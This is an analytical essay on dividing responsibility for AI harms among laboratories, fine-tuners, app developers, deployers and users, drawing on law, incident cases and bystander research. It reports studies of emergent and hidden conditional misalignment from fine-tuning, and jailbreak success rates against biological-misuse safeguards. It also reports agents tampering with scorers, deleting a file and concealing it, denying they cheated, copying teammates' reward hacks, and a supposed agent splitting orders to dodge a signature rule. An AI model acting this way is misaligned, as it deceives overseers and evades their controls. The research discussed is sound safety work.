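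In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that training on insecure code mostly erodes what the laboratory had taught the model earlier. He compared three versions of Alibaba's model: one without safety training, one with it, and one further trained on insecure code. The insecure-code version was about as likely to produce a particular harmful answer as the version without safety training. Giordani doesn't claim to have proved the cause, but if he is right, a fine-tuner should at least rerun the laboratory's safety tests, because they check the behaviour that further training is most likely to have eroded.

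A fine-tuner might reply that no sensible firm trains a model on 6,000 acts of sabotage, and that real training data is mostly good, with some bad examples that nobody noticed. There is some evidence that good data helps. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports, with ordinary conversations making up half of the training data. Five of the models showed negligible misalignment. The sixth, trained on the financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, although the same data had little effect on a different starting model. A firm therefore can't assume that its model is safe just because another firm used similar data without trouble.

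Good data can also hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the training data. The model now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, even when only 20% of its training data was insecure code.

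In another experiment, they trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The models behaved well until a question mentioned the sea or fishing. One version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair a model that had learned from insecure code by training it on 10,000 good examples. This removed almost all the misalignment on the standard questions, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned when the prompt resembled code. That is an improvement, but the remaining misalignment is easy to miss. A tester who read 50 of these answers would have less than a one in five chance of seeing a misaligned one, and would need to read about 730 for a 95% chance.

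These experiments used artificial data and mostly measured what models said, so they don't show how often commercial fine-tuning produces a dangerous model. But they do give a fine-tuner good reason to test after every round of training, including a round intended to fix an earlier one. They also suggest that the fine-tuner should test with questions in the formats its customers will use and in formats that resemble its own training data. A purchasing agent, for example, might send the model order forms instead of chatty questions. The fine-tuner can do this testing better than the laboratory or the app developer because it knows its training data best.

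An app developer has to test again when the underlying model changes, or when it adds a tool or rewrites the system prompt. The amount of testing can vary with the change. A developer who rewords a greeting can run a few hundred automated questions before and after the edit and compare the answers, but a firm that trains a model on virology needs people who can recognise a dangerous answer about viruses.

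### Regulating thousands of small firms

It is harder to say whether the law should require all this. Williams and colleagues consider three possibilities: regulating the downstream firms directly, making laboratories responsible for limiting what those firms can do, or relying on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

Direct regulation would let an official act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the laboratory. It would also make clear to well-meaning firms what they have to do. The main objection is the number of models and firms it would cover. By early 2025 the model hub Hugging Face reportedly held more than 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. If each of those clients had to spend $20,000 on safety testing, the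 total would be $360 million, most of it paid by firms that had made only low-risk changes, such as adding their refund policy to a chatbot. Small firms might give up, or ignore the rules because they expected nobody to check. Many also lack the access to the original model that they would need to find out which safeguards their changes had weakened.

Placing the duty on laboratories would mean regulating far fewer companies. A laboratory could test how further training changes its model, screen customers who want to do that training, and block training on dangerous material. Williams and colleagues compare this with European rules on chemicals that can be used to make bombs, under which a seller must check the buyer's purpose and report suspicious purchases. But a laboratory can't foresee every modification, and it has little control over a model it has published for download. If the rules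 made it liable for everything its customers did, it might forbid useful modifications or keep much more of their data. It could also set up a separate company to do the training that the rules forbade it to do.

Liability law and guidance are the cheapest option and would burden careful firms least. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and a victim may struggle to prove which firm's change was to blame. Guidance can still be useful. Williams and colleagues suggest advising firms to modify only models whose developers supply technical documentation and accept incident reports, which would put some pressure on developers to do both.

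They recommend starting with guidance, requiring laboratories to plan for modifications, and regulating downstream firms only if those measures prove insufficient. Even then, a firm would have duties only if it modified an already regulated model and either knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to believe it had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the laboratory. These firms would register with a regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

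This would spare most small firms, but it depends too much on what a firm knows. A fine-tuner may cause emergent misalignment without knowing it, and the less it tests, the less reason it has to suspect a problem. Developers who build one module also tend to regard the rest as someone else's concern. A better rule would require everyone who retrains a regulated model to run a basic test before and after, and would reserve registration and expert testing for firms with bad results or plainly dangerous data. The basic test could be automatic, and the laboratory could supply it. A rule this light would have to be combined with strong duties on laboratories because, in an economic model, weak rules aimed mainly at downstream firms can make AI less safe.

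Aviation regulators already sort modifications by size. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to an airliner must obtain a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part, while minor changes need much less scrutiny. AI regulators could likewise certify the whole modified system. Sorting the changes would be harder, because engineers can usually predict which changes to an aircraft are minor, whereas fine-tuning a model on 6,000 coding examples would have looked minor before its effects were known.

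### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if its training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the firm can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the Act's computation thresholds instead. For most general-purpose models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it can add to the original provider's documentation rather than starting again. If the original is one of the most capable models, which are subject to the Act's rules on systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce those risks.

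Suppose a laboratory trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A fine-tuner becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of that amount itself, or 10²⁵ operations.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the data. If a firm fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on a dataset the size of Betley's, with 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it trains on 3 million tokens. That takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ operations, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The firm could repeat this training more than five million times before reaching the threshold. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

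The rule does have a sensible purpose. A firm that can afford 10²⁵ operations has the money and staff to do a laboratory's tests, and its model may be far more capable than the original. Computation is also fairly easy to measure, and a firm can estimate it before training starts.

But computation is a poor guide to the danger from smaller changes. A fine-tuner can remove a model's refusals with little computation, and fine-tuning that makes a model much more capable typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that regulators like measures such as computation because they are easy to define, although they are often poor measures of the harm a model could do. They would regulate uses and effects instead. This approach is attractive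 for hiring or lending, where the user is a firm regulators can inspect. It works less well against pandemics, because someone who wants to start one won't comply with rules on how to use a biology model.

A better test would combine computation with other signs of danger. Regulators could ask whether the training data concerns weapons, whether the firm has altered the safeguards, and whether the modified model does much better on dangerous tasks. It is hard to separate weapons data from ordinary biology data, and nobody can measure a model's new abilities until after training. Still, this test would give regulators a reason to examine the second firm's virology data, which the one-third rule does not.

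App developers come under a different part of the AI Act. The third firm is the provider of an AI system, but most duties on system providers apply only to high-risk systems, and buying laboratory supplies isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. From December 2027, a firm that substantially modifies a listed high-risk system, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, will take on the provider's duties for it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and fairly stable risks afterwards. An ordering agent fits that assumption poorly, because the app developer could connect it to a new supplier next month without any training.

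Both firms in the example may therefore comply with the AI Act while doing very little about the danger. Their moral duties don't depend on these thresholds. The second firm has made a model more useful to someone who wants to build a virus, and it owes the same care whether the training took 10¹⁸ or 10²⁵ operations.

### Choosing the model

An app developer that can't retrain a model or inspect its weights can still choose a different one. Developers often choose on price and ability, but models also differ greatly in how they behave. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's own safety tests. One test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each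 model cheated.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also varied among models from the same company. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal describes a run in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and reported nothing.

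If the research company requires a signature for orders above $5,000, a purchasing agent inclined to cheat might split a $9,000 order in two to avoid it. An app developer makes its product less safe if it picks a model with a high cheating rate when it could afford a better one that would do the job. Published rates now make it harder for developers to claim that they can't compare models, and may also give laboratories a commercial reason to reduce cheating.

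However, a low score doesn't relieve the developer of its other duties, because twenty-five scenarios can't cover every job and other tests have been less reassuring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks in July and caught all five cheating. Most didn't admit it when asked. An app developer should therefore keep its own record of what the agent does instead of relying on the agent's account.

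A model may also cheat at a different rate when several agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, and most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected. If the third firm uses a team of agents to compare suppliers, it has to test the team, and it should probably delete rejected work from the agents' shared record.

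For catastrophic risk, Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against biological misuse are more relevant than its tests of cheating. They measure how often attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeed, which was 2.9% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and more than a 99% chance with Neon. If the app developer closed the account after three attempts, the chances would be about 8% and 17%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a determined person can open another account. But the app developer can reduce the risk more by limiting attempts than by switching between these two models, provided that it can recognise the attempts.

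## What do deployers and users owe?

The app developer in the example can limit what its agent buys, but it can't tell whether a particular order makes sense. The research company can, because it knows whether any of its projects needs a certain strain of bacteria, whether its laboratory can contain the strain, and whether the employee who asked for it works on that project. The parties upstream see at most a product code, which is the same for every buyer.

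### Danger that depends on the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in a 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property". One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious file or giving up a password. If a model writes a persuasive email asking staff to read an attached document, the harm comes from the attachment, which the model has no access to, and not from the text. A model trained to refuse such requests would also refuse a lot of ordinary office work. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. They wanted most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

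They repeated the argument in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", but later evidence suggests that the model matters more than they acknowledged. In Gray Swan's tests, the highest cheating rate was almost 80 times the lowest, and the setting can't explain the difference because it was the same for every model. Phishing is also an example that favours their argument, since the text of the email is harmless by itself. Instructions for making a virus spread more easily, by contrast, are dangerous in almost any setting, so a refusal built into the model leaves most users no worse off. The setting matters enough to justify giving deployers duties, but that is a weak reason to relieve laboratories of theirs.

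BSA, a trade group for software companies such as Microsoft, turns the point about settings into advice for legislators in its June 2026 paper, *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. It wants the law to give each company only the responsibilities that fit its role. Like Reed and colleagues, BSA observes that each party knows its own part of the chain and little about the rest. It concludes that the deployer is generally best placed to judge whether a use matches the system's purpose, arrange human oversight, review the outputs, take complaints and notice conditions that affect performance.

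This is mostly right about what each party knows. But many of BSA's members sell AI to the companies that would take on these duties, and the paper doesn't address how much a developer could find out if it tried. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers processes every request its customers send. If it doesn't know how they use the model, that is partly its own choice, though it may have a good reason, such as protecting customers' trade secrets.

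BSA's precedent comes from privacy law, which distinguishes a "controller", who decides how and why to process personal data, from a "processor", who handles the data on the controller's instructions. The comparison makes laboratories look less responsible than they are. A payroll firm processes salaries as the employer instructs, but a laboratory has already decided what its model will refuse and how it will behave when the instructions don't cover a situation. Under EU privacy law, even a processor must keep the data secure and tell the controller about a breach.

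### A strike in Iran

Some suppliers see almost nothing of how their products are used. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, American forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in it. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

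If a laboratory can't find out even months later whether its model was involved in a disaster, it could not have prevented the disaster by monitoring. Only the military could have checked whether its information about the building was current, so it had the duty to check. The laboratory's duties as supplier come mostly before the sale. It has to decide whether its model is reliable enough for a setting it will never observe, and it can require the buyer to report serious failures as a condition of the sale.

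Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. How much protection this gives depends on how much time and information that person has. Maven reportedly helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Many teams work in parallel, so each person may have had much longer than that, but outsiders cannot know.

### Duties of the organisation in charge

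Before using a system, a deployer should ask whether it suits the task. The deployer then has to set limits, appoint people to supervise, watch the results and stop using the system if something goes wrong. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act will require most of this from December 2027. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they will also have to suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

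An ordering agent doesn't count as high-risk, but the research company has the same reasons to take these steps. For instance, it could require a second signature from its biosafety officer on any order for a living organism. No upstream party could arrange this, because none of them knows who the officer is.

Deployers can easily neglect the duty to report problems upstream. Suppose the company notices that the agent splits large orders to avoid the signature rule, and responds by requiring a signature for every order. This protects the company, but every other customer's agent still has the fault. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. Deployers can help close these gaps by reporting what they see.

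Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, offer some evidence that companies pay less attention to the risks of AI they only deploy. They matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies must publish for American investors, and identified each system's provider and deployer using the AI Act's definitions. Companies that had provided the system had already warned of that type of risk in 58% of cases, compared with 38% for companies that both provided and deployed it and 24% for those that only deployed it. In one 2018 incident, a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. The records don't show who made the machine, and Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI.

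The gap between providers and deployers may exaggerate how much their attention to risk differs. Tesla had warned investors of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. Private drivers don't count as deployers, so many of its crashes presumably fall in the group with the highest figure. Companies also need to warn investors only about risks that matter financially, and a shop with one chatbot may reasonably decide that its chatbot poses no such risk. But a company that has never told investors about a risk may not have assigned anyone to manage it.

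A deployer also can't transfer its duty to the software. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to honor. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline also argued that the passenger could have found the correct policy on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of the website against another.

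### How operators absorb blame

Many deployers meet their duty of oversight by assigning a person to approve what the system does or take over when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in a 2019 paper that this person can become a "moral crumple zone". The person takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

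One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Many early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding what was happening, though the designers had given them a panel that made the mistake easy.

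The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg has the same structure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The driver, alone in the car, was watching a video on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided years earlier not to charge the company.

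Ryan Conmy, Habli and Al-Qaddoumi (2023), in *What's my role?*, use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for outputs she didn't create and may not understand well enough to judge. A deployer can apply their proposed remedy in advance by writing down, for each task in building and running a system, who is responsible for what and which resources the task needs, and then looking for gaps that affect safety. They tried the method on the Uber crash and on a system that predicts complications of diabetes. If the research company did this for its agent, it would have to write down that the employee is responsible for detecting dangerous orders and list what she needs to detect them. It would then see that she has almost none of it.

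The British Post Office scandal shows that users can be blamed for a system's faults. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices of theft, fraud or false accounting, largely on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that reported money missing when it wasn't. Their contracts made them responsible for shortfalls, and when they complained, the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having problems. Horizon used no AI, but they were in the position of an AI user today because they couldn't inspect the system, and the organisations that could inspect it had an interest in believing that it worked.

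Operators still have duties. A driver paid to watch the road shouldn't watch a video. But her employer should also expect her attention to drift, because people are bad at watching for rare events. Suppose the ordering agent makes one dangerous order in 10,000 and an employee approves 50 orders a day. The employee would see a dangerous order once every 200 working days, on average. By then she would have approved thousands of harmless orders and come to see reading them as a waste of time.

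Airports have the same difficulty with baggage screening, where real bombs are extremely rare. Their software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures, which keeps the screeners alert and lets the airport measure how many they miss. The research company could similarly insert a fake suspicious order every week. Her approval is a real safeguard if the employee catches nine in ten, but if she catches only one in ten, the company can no longer claim, even internally, that a human checks the orders.

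### "Users can check"

Checking is part of an operator's job, but Google tried to give a similar duty to everyone who uses its search engine. Google shows an AI Overview, a summary that a model writes from other websites, above many search results. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which the search box suggested, got a summary that began with "yes". The summary described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked it to subscription traps and to companies with which it had no connection.

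The publisher and one of its subsidiaries sued. On 28 May, the regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the legal theory much more unusual, because the court held Google directly liable instead of treating it as an intermediary for other people's statements.

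Google had argued that users can see from the links that a summary comes from other websites, that they can check it, and that they know not to trust AI blindly. In its judgment, LG München I (2026), the court gave three answers:

- The summary made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The first source listed didn't mention the publisher at all.
- A false statement doesn't become acceptable because a reader could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the headline.
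- If everyone had to open every link, the summary would lose most of the usefulness that Google claims for it.

The third and most damaging answer is that Google can check summaries more easily than users can. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of AI Overviews contained mistakes. If checking a summary takes two minutes, a user spends an average of 20 minutes for each error she finds, and would do better to read the links instead. Google could compare a summary with its sources automatically. The court noted that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, and that Google hadn't made this comparison even after the publishers complained.

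Google's defence also doesn't account for the harm to the publishers, who weren't relying on the summary. However careful they were, they couldn't have stopped strangers from believing it. A user's duty to check mainly protects that user, and it protects other people only if nearly every user checks.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction from a lower court, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The company maintained that its summaries "reflect" information already on the web, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, partly because users understand that the summaries draw on other websites,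 according to the law firm Grünecker's commentary, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The cases concerned different areas of law, so both rulings could stand. But knowing that a summary draws on other websites doesn't help readers spot a claim that appears on none of them.

### Terms of use

Companies also point to rules the user broke. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. In its court reply that November, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. In the terms, OpenAI also told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. The company added that ChatGPT had urged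 him more than 100 times to seek help.

Some responsibility can shift to a competent adult who knowingly gets around a safeguard, but very little shifts to a teenager in crisis, whom the safeguard is meant to protect. According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, the company had far more warning than he had from its terms. Courts will have more opportunities to consider such defences, since eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

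The defence is stronger when users act maliciously. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and in some cases children, and Grok posted the results publicly. X responded that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The people who asked for these images did wrong, and no fault in the product excuses them.

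But X deployed Grok, and punishing users one at a time couldn't have contained the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly three every second. In mid-January X announced technical restrictions on editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X could presumably have introduced these restrictions before releasing the feature.

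Punishing users also requires identifying them. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected before narrowing their sample, 3,828 involved malicious use. In 45% of those, the records list neither a provider nor a deployer, so nobody could tell from them whose terms the user had broken. Terms of use are still worth having because they let a company close an account without an argument. But if a company doesn't enforce its rule against misuse, the rule mainly helps the company defend itself.

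### What is left for the user

A user who sets out to hurt people violates a general duty that has nothing to do with AI. Other users' duties depend on what they can see and do. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They deserved the fine because they were trained to look up cases, could have done so in minutes, and had a duty to the court that existed long before chatbots. Air Canada's passenger had no comparable training and no reason to doubt the airline's own website.

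The ordinary user falls between these cases. She can't test a model, but she knows what she asked for. She should tell the system the truth about her purpose, leave its safeguards alone, and not rely on it for anything dangerous that she can't judge. If it does something strange, she should tell somebody. These duties take little expertise, and together they provide information that nobody upstream can get any other way.

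The employee at the research company owes this much and a little more, because approving orders is part of her job. If she sees a toxin she never requested in an order and approves it because she wants to go home, she has done something wrong. Her company has also done something wrong if it lets her approve an order with one click but makes her fill in a form and wait two days for her supplies if she queries it.

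## Does dividing the work weaken each person's sense of responsibility?

An employee who sees a strange order may approve it because she thinks the app developer would have blocked anything dangerous. The app developer may think the laboratory has trained its model to refuse such orders, and the laboratory may think research companies check what they buy. Each belief is reasonable, but if they all rely on one another, nobody checks the order. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people who share a task behave this way, though mostly on students and in situations much simpler than an AI supply chain.

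### Many hands

The phrase "many hands" comes from political theory. Thompson used it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) to describe modern governments, where many officials contribute to each decision. When something goes wrong, people usually blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome, acted freely and knew what she was doing.

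*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) argues that when people blame only the organisation, either all its members are equally guilty or all are excused, whatever each of them did. It adds that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else who was responsible.

Thompson's remedy is to describe the failure more exactly. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the environmental harm from a huge oil spill, but it is easier to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. No single person in the AI example would have caused an epidemic, but somebody at the third firm decided that the agent could order bacteria without a signature. That person's manager can't plead ignorance just because he didn't foresee that particular decision, since some kinds of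 mistake are so common that any competent manager should expect them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and described four barriers to accountability:

- Many hands: a system has so many makers and components that a mistake is hard to trace.
- Bugs: developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is to blame.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine that has taken over a job, although a machine can't bear moral blame.
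- Ownership without liability: companies own and sell software while their terms of service deny responsibility for what it does.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning has strengthened these barriers. A developer who dismissed an error as a bug in 1996 was often just avoiding blame. Today, if a model correctly classifies 94% of skin images as cancerous or harmless, its developer can describe any particular mistake as part of the expected 6%. This is partly fair, because nobody can build a model that never makes mistakes. But somebody still decided that 94% was good enough for the purpose, and that person can be asked to justify the decision.

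The problem of many hands now also recurs within the components of a product. An app developer's product may contain a model that is itself the work of hundreds of people, built with tools from other companies. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless think tracing a harm through these layers is a solvable technical problem. That seems right if the parties keep records, but records only help after the harm has happened. Preventing harm depends more on whether people take less care when they are one of many.

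### "I didn't make the gun"

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI about which ethical problems they thought they could and should address. The participants lived in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa, and all but one identified as men. They included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven open-source contributors.

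Almost all of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed worked in a modular way. Each module in a large software system does one job and hides its inner workings, so other people can use it without understanding it. This lets many people work on the system at once. Widder and Nafus argue that modularity also gives engineers a respectable reason to ignore whatever happens outside their own module.

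Participants far upstream thought their work was too general for them to be responsible for any particular harm. One compared it to making equipment for manufacturing pipes. He said that if a customer used the equipment to make gun barrels, he didn't know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

An engineer in the middle of the chain assembled a machine translation demo from open-source components. He didn't take full responsibility for the components because other people had built them. He also didn't expect to deal with biased translations, because he thought the next engineer would know about bias. He held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible.

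Further downstream, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that program managers stood between him and the users. He also distrusted Facebook, which supplied the headset and platform his product depended on. Participants generally believed that control over harm increases downstream, as the possible uses narrow. If so, responsibility should have fallen on people like him, but he too assigned it to others.

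These people knew that AI could do harm. Widder's summary of the study, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (2023), attributes their attitude partly to what they didn't know. Modular work splits up the knowledge needed to answer an ethical question, and people find it hard to feel responsible for questions they can't answer. A student building software to detect cancer, for example, didn't know enough about X-ray machines to understand the limits of his own data.

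Companies also gave the work to the wrong people. One participant, who talked to customers as part of his job, thought he might complete ethics assessments better than the engineers who usually did them, but it wasn't his role. Another said nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI. Some teams passed the assessment forms to contractors.

Dividing the work does not always weaken responsibility. One engineer inspected the training videos for a project that the client called "object tracking" and saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client withdrew. She may have been the only person who had watched the videos, and after watching them she no longer saw the harm as somebody else's concern. But the team stopped only one project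 and did not tell the client why, like a developer who pretends that a request is technically impossible.

The 27 interviews can't show that modular work causes this attitude, because the researchers found some participants through their own contacts and had no comparison group of engineers who build a whole product themselves. Some participants were partly right to place responsibility elsewhere, since the inventor of a general training method can do little about one customer's misuse. But they can't all have been right, because people at every stage said it lay with a different stage.

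Widder and Nafus propose "located accountability", an idea they take from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. It starts from what an engineer knows, whom she deals with, and which uses her work makes easier or harder, whereas most ethics checklists ask her to foresee every use of her work. One participant's team, for instance, had removed parts of a tool that would have made it easy to turn a program that detects faces into one that identifies people. A determined person could still do it, but with more effort.

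Each party knows only part of what matters, so they have to combine their knowledge. Widder and Nafus suggest that each firm could add what it learns to a document passed along with the model, and that customers could question suppliers before buying and write the answers into the contract. More radically, developers could give up general-purpose modules and build software together with the people it affects. One team did this for a vaccination project, meeting community health workers every week for 19 months. No laboratory could do that for everyone its model might affect. But the third firm in the example could easily ask the second what its biology model produced when tested with questions about viruses, and the second firm would then need an answer.

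### The student in the next room

The murder of Kitty Genovese prompted the best-known experiment on shared responsibility. In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched a man kill her and done nothing. The newspaper later acknowledged that it had greatly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had seen, but by then the story had inspired decades of research.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student believed that one, two or five others were taking part, but the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures. Later he began to stammer and choke, asked for help and said he was going to die. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out whether anyone else had gone for help.

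| Other witnesses, as the student believed | Students who reported the seizure before the voice was cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness would have reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula. If each of *n* witnesses independently has a chance *p* of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For five witnesses this is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Each student was much less likely to act when she thought others could hear, but there would also have been more students who could help, and by the end of the seizure the two effects almost cancelled out. The close match is partly luck, since only 13 students were tested at each of the smallest and largest group sizes.

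The victim would still have waited longer in the larger group. After 45 seconds, a single witness had about a 50% chance of having helped, while none of the students who believed there were four other witnesses had done so. A short delay hardly matters when a firm has several months to decide whether to test a model, but it matters a great deal when an agent is already placing orders. The formula also assumes that each party acts independently, which AI firms don't do if they share filters or rely on the same test report.

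Many of the students who did nothing were worried. Their hands trembled, and they asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide whether to help. Afterwards, students in the larger groups said that the presence of others hadn't affected them, but the results show that it had. Similarly, an engineer may be wrong even if she sincerely believes that she would speak up about a warning however many colleagues had also seen it.

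Evidence from real streets is more encouraging. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues published a study of surveillance footage of public arguments and fights in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. Somebody intervened in most of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. This is compatible with the intercom experiment, because a larger crowd can be more likely to produce at least one helper even if each person in it is less likely to help.

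People in a street can see that a fight is happening and whether anyone is dealing with it, but the students could see neither. Firms in an AI supply chain are usually more like the students, since an order for a toxin looks much like any other order and few firms publish enough about their tests for others to know what they checked. If the laboratory told the app developer which tests it had skipped, the developer could no longer assume that somebody had run them.

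### Passing on the blame

Dividing work can also affect whom others blame, and people who expect to escape blame may act on that expectation. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with students in groups of four. One student in each group, the decider, chose how to split 20 points worth about $2.40 each. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair split gave 9 each to the decider and a deputy and 1 each to two recipients. In some versions, the decider could let the deputy choose instead. In some, a recipient could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

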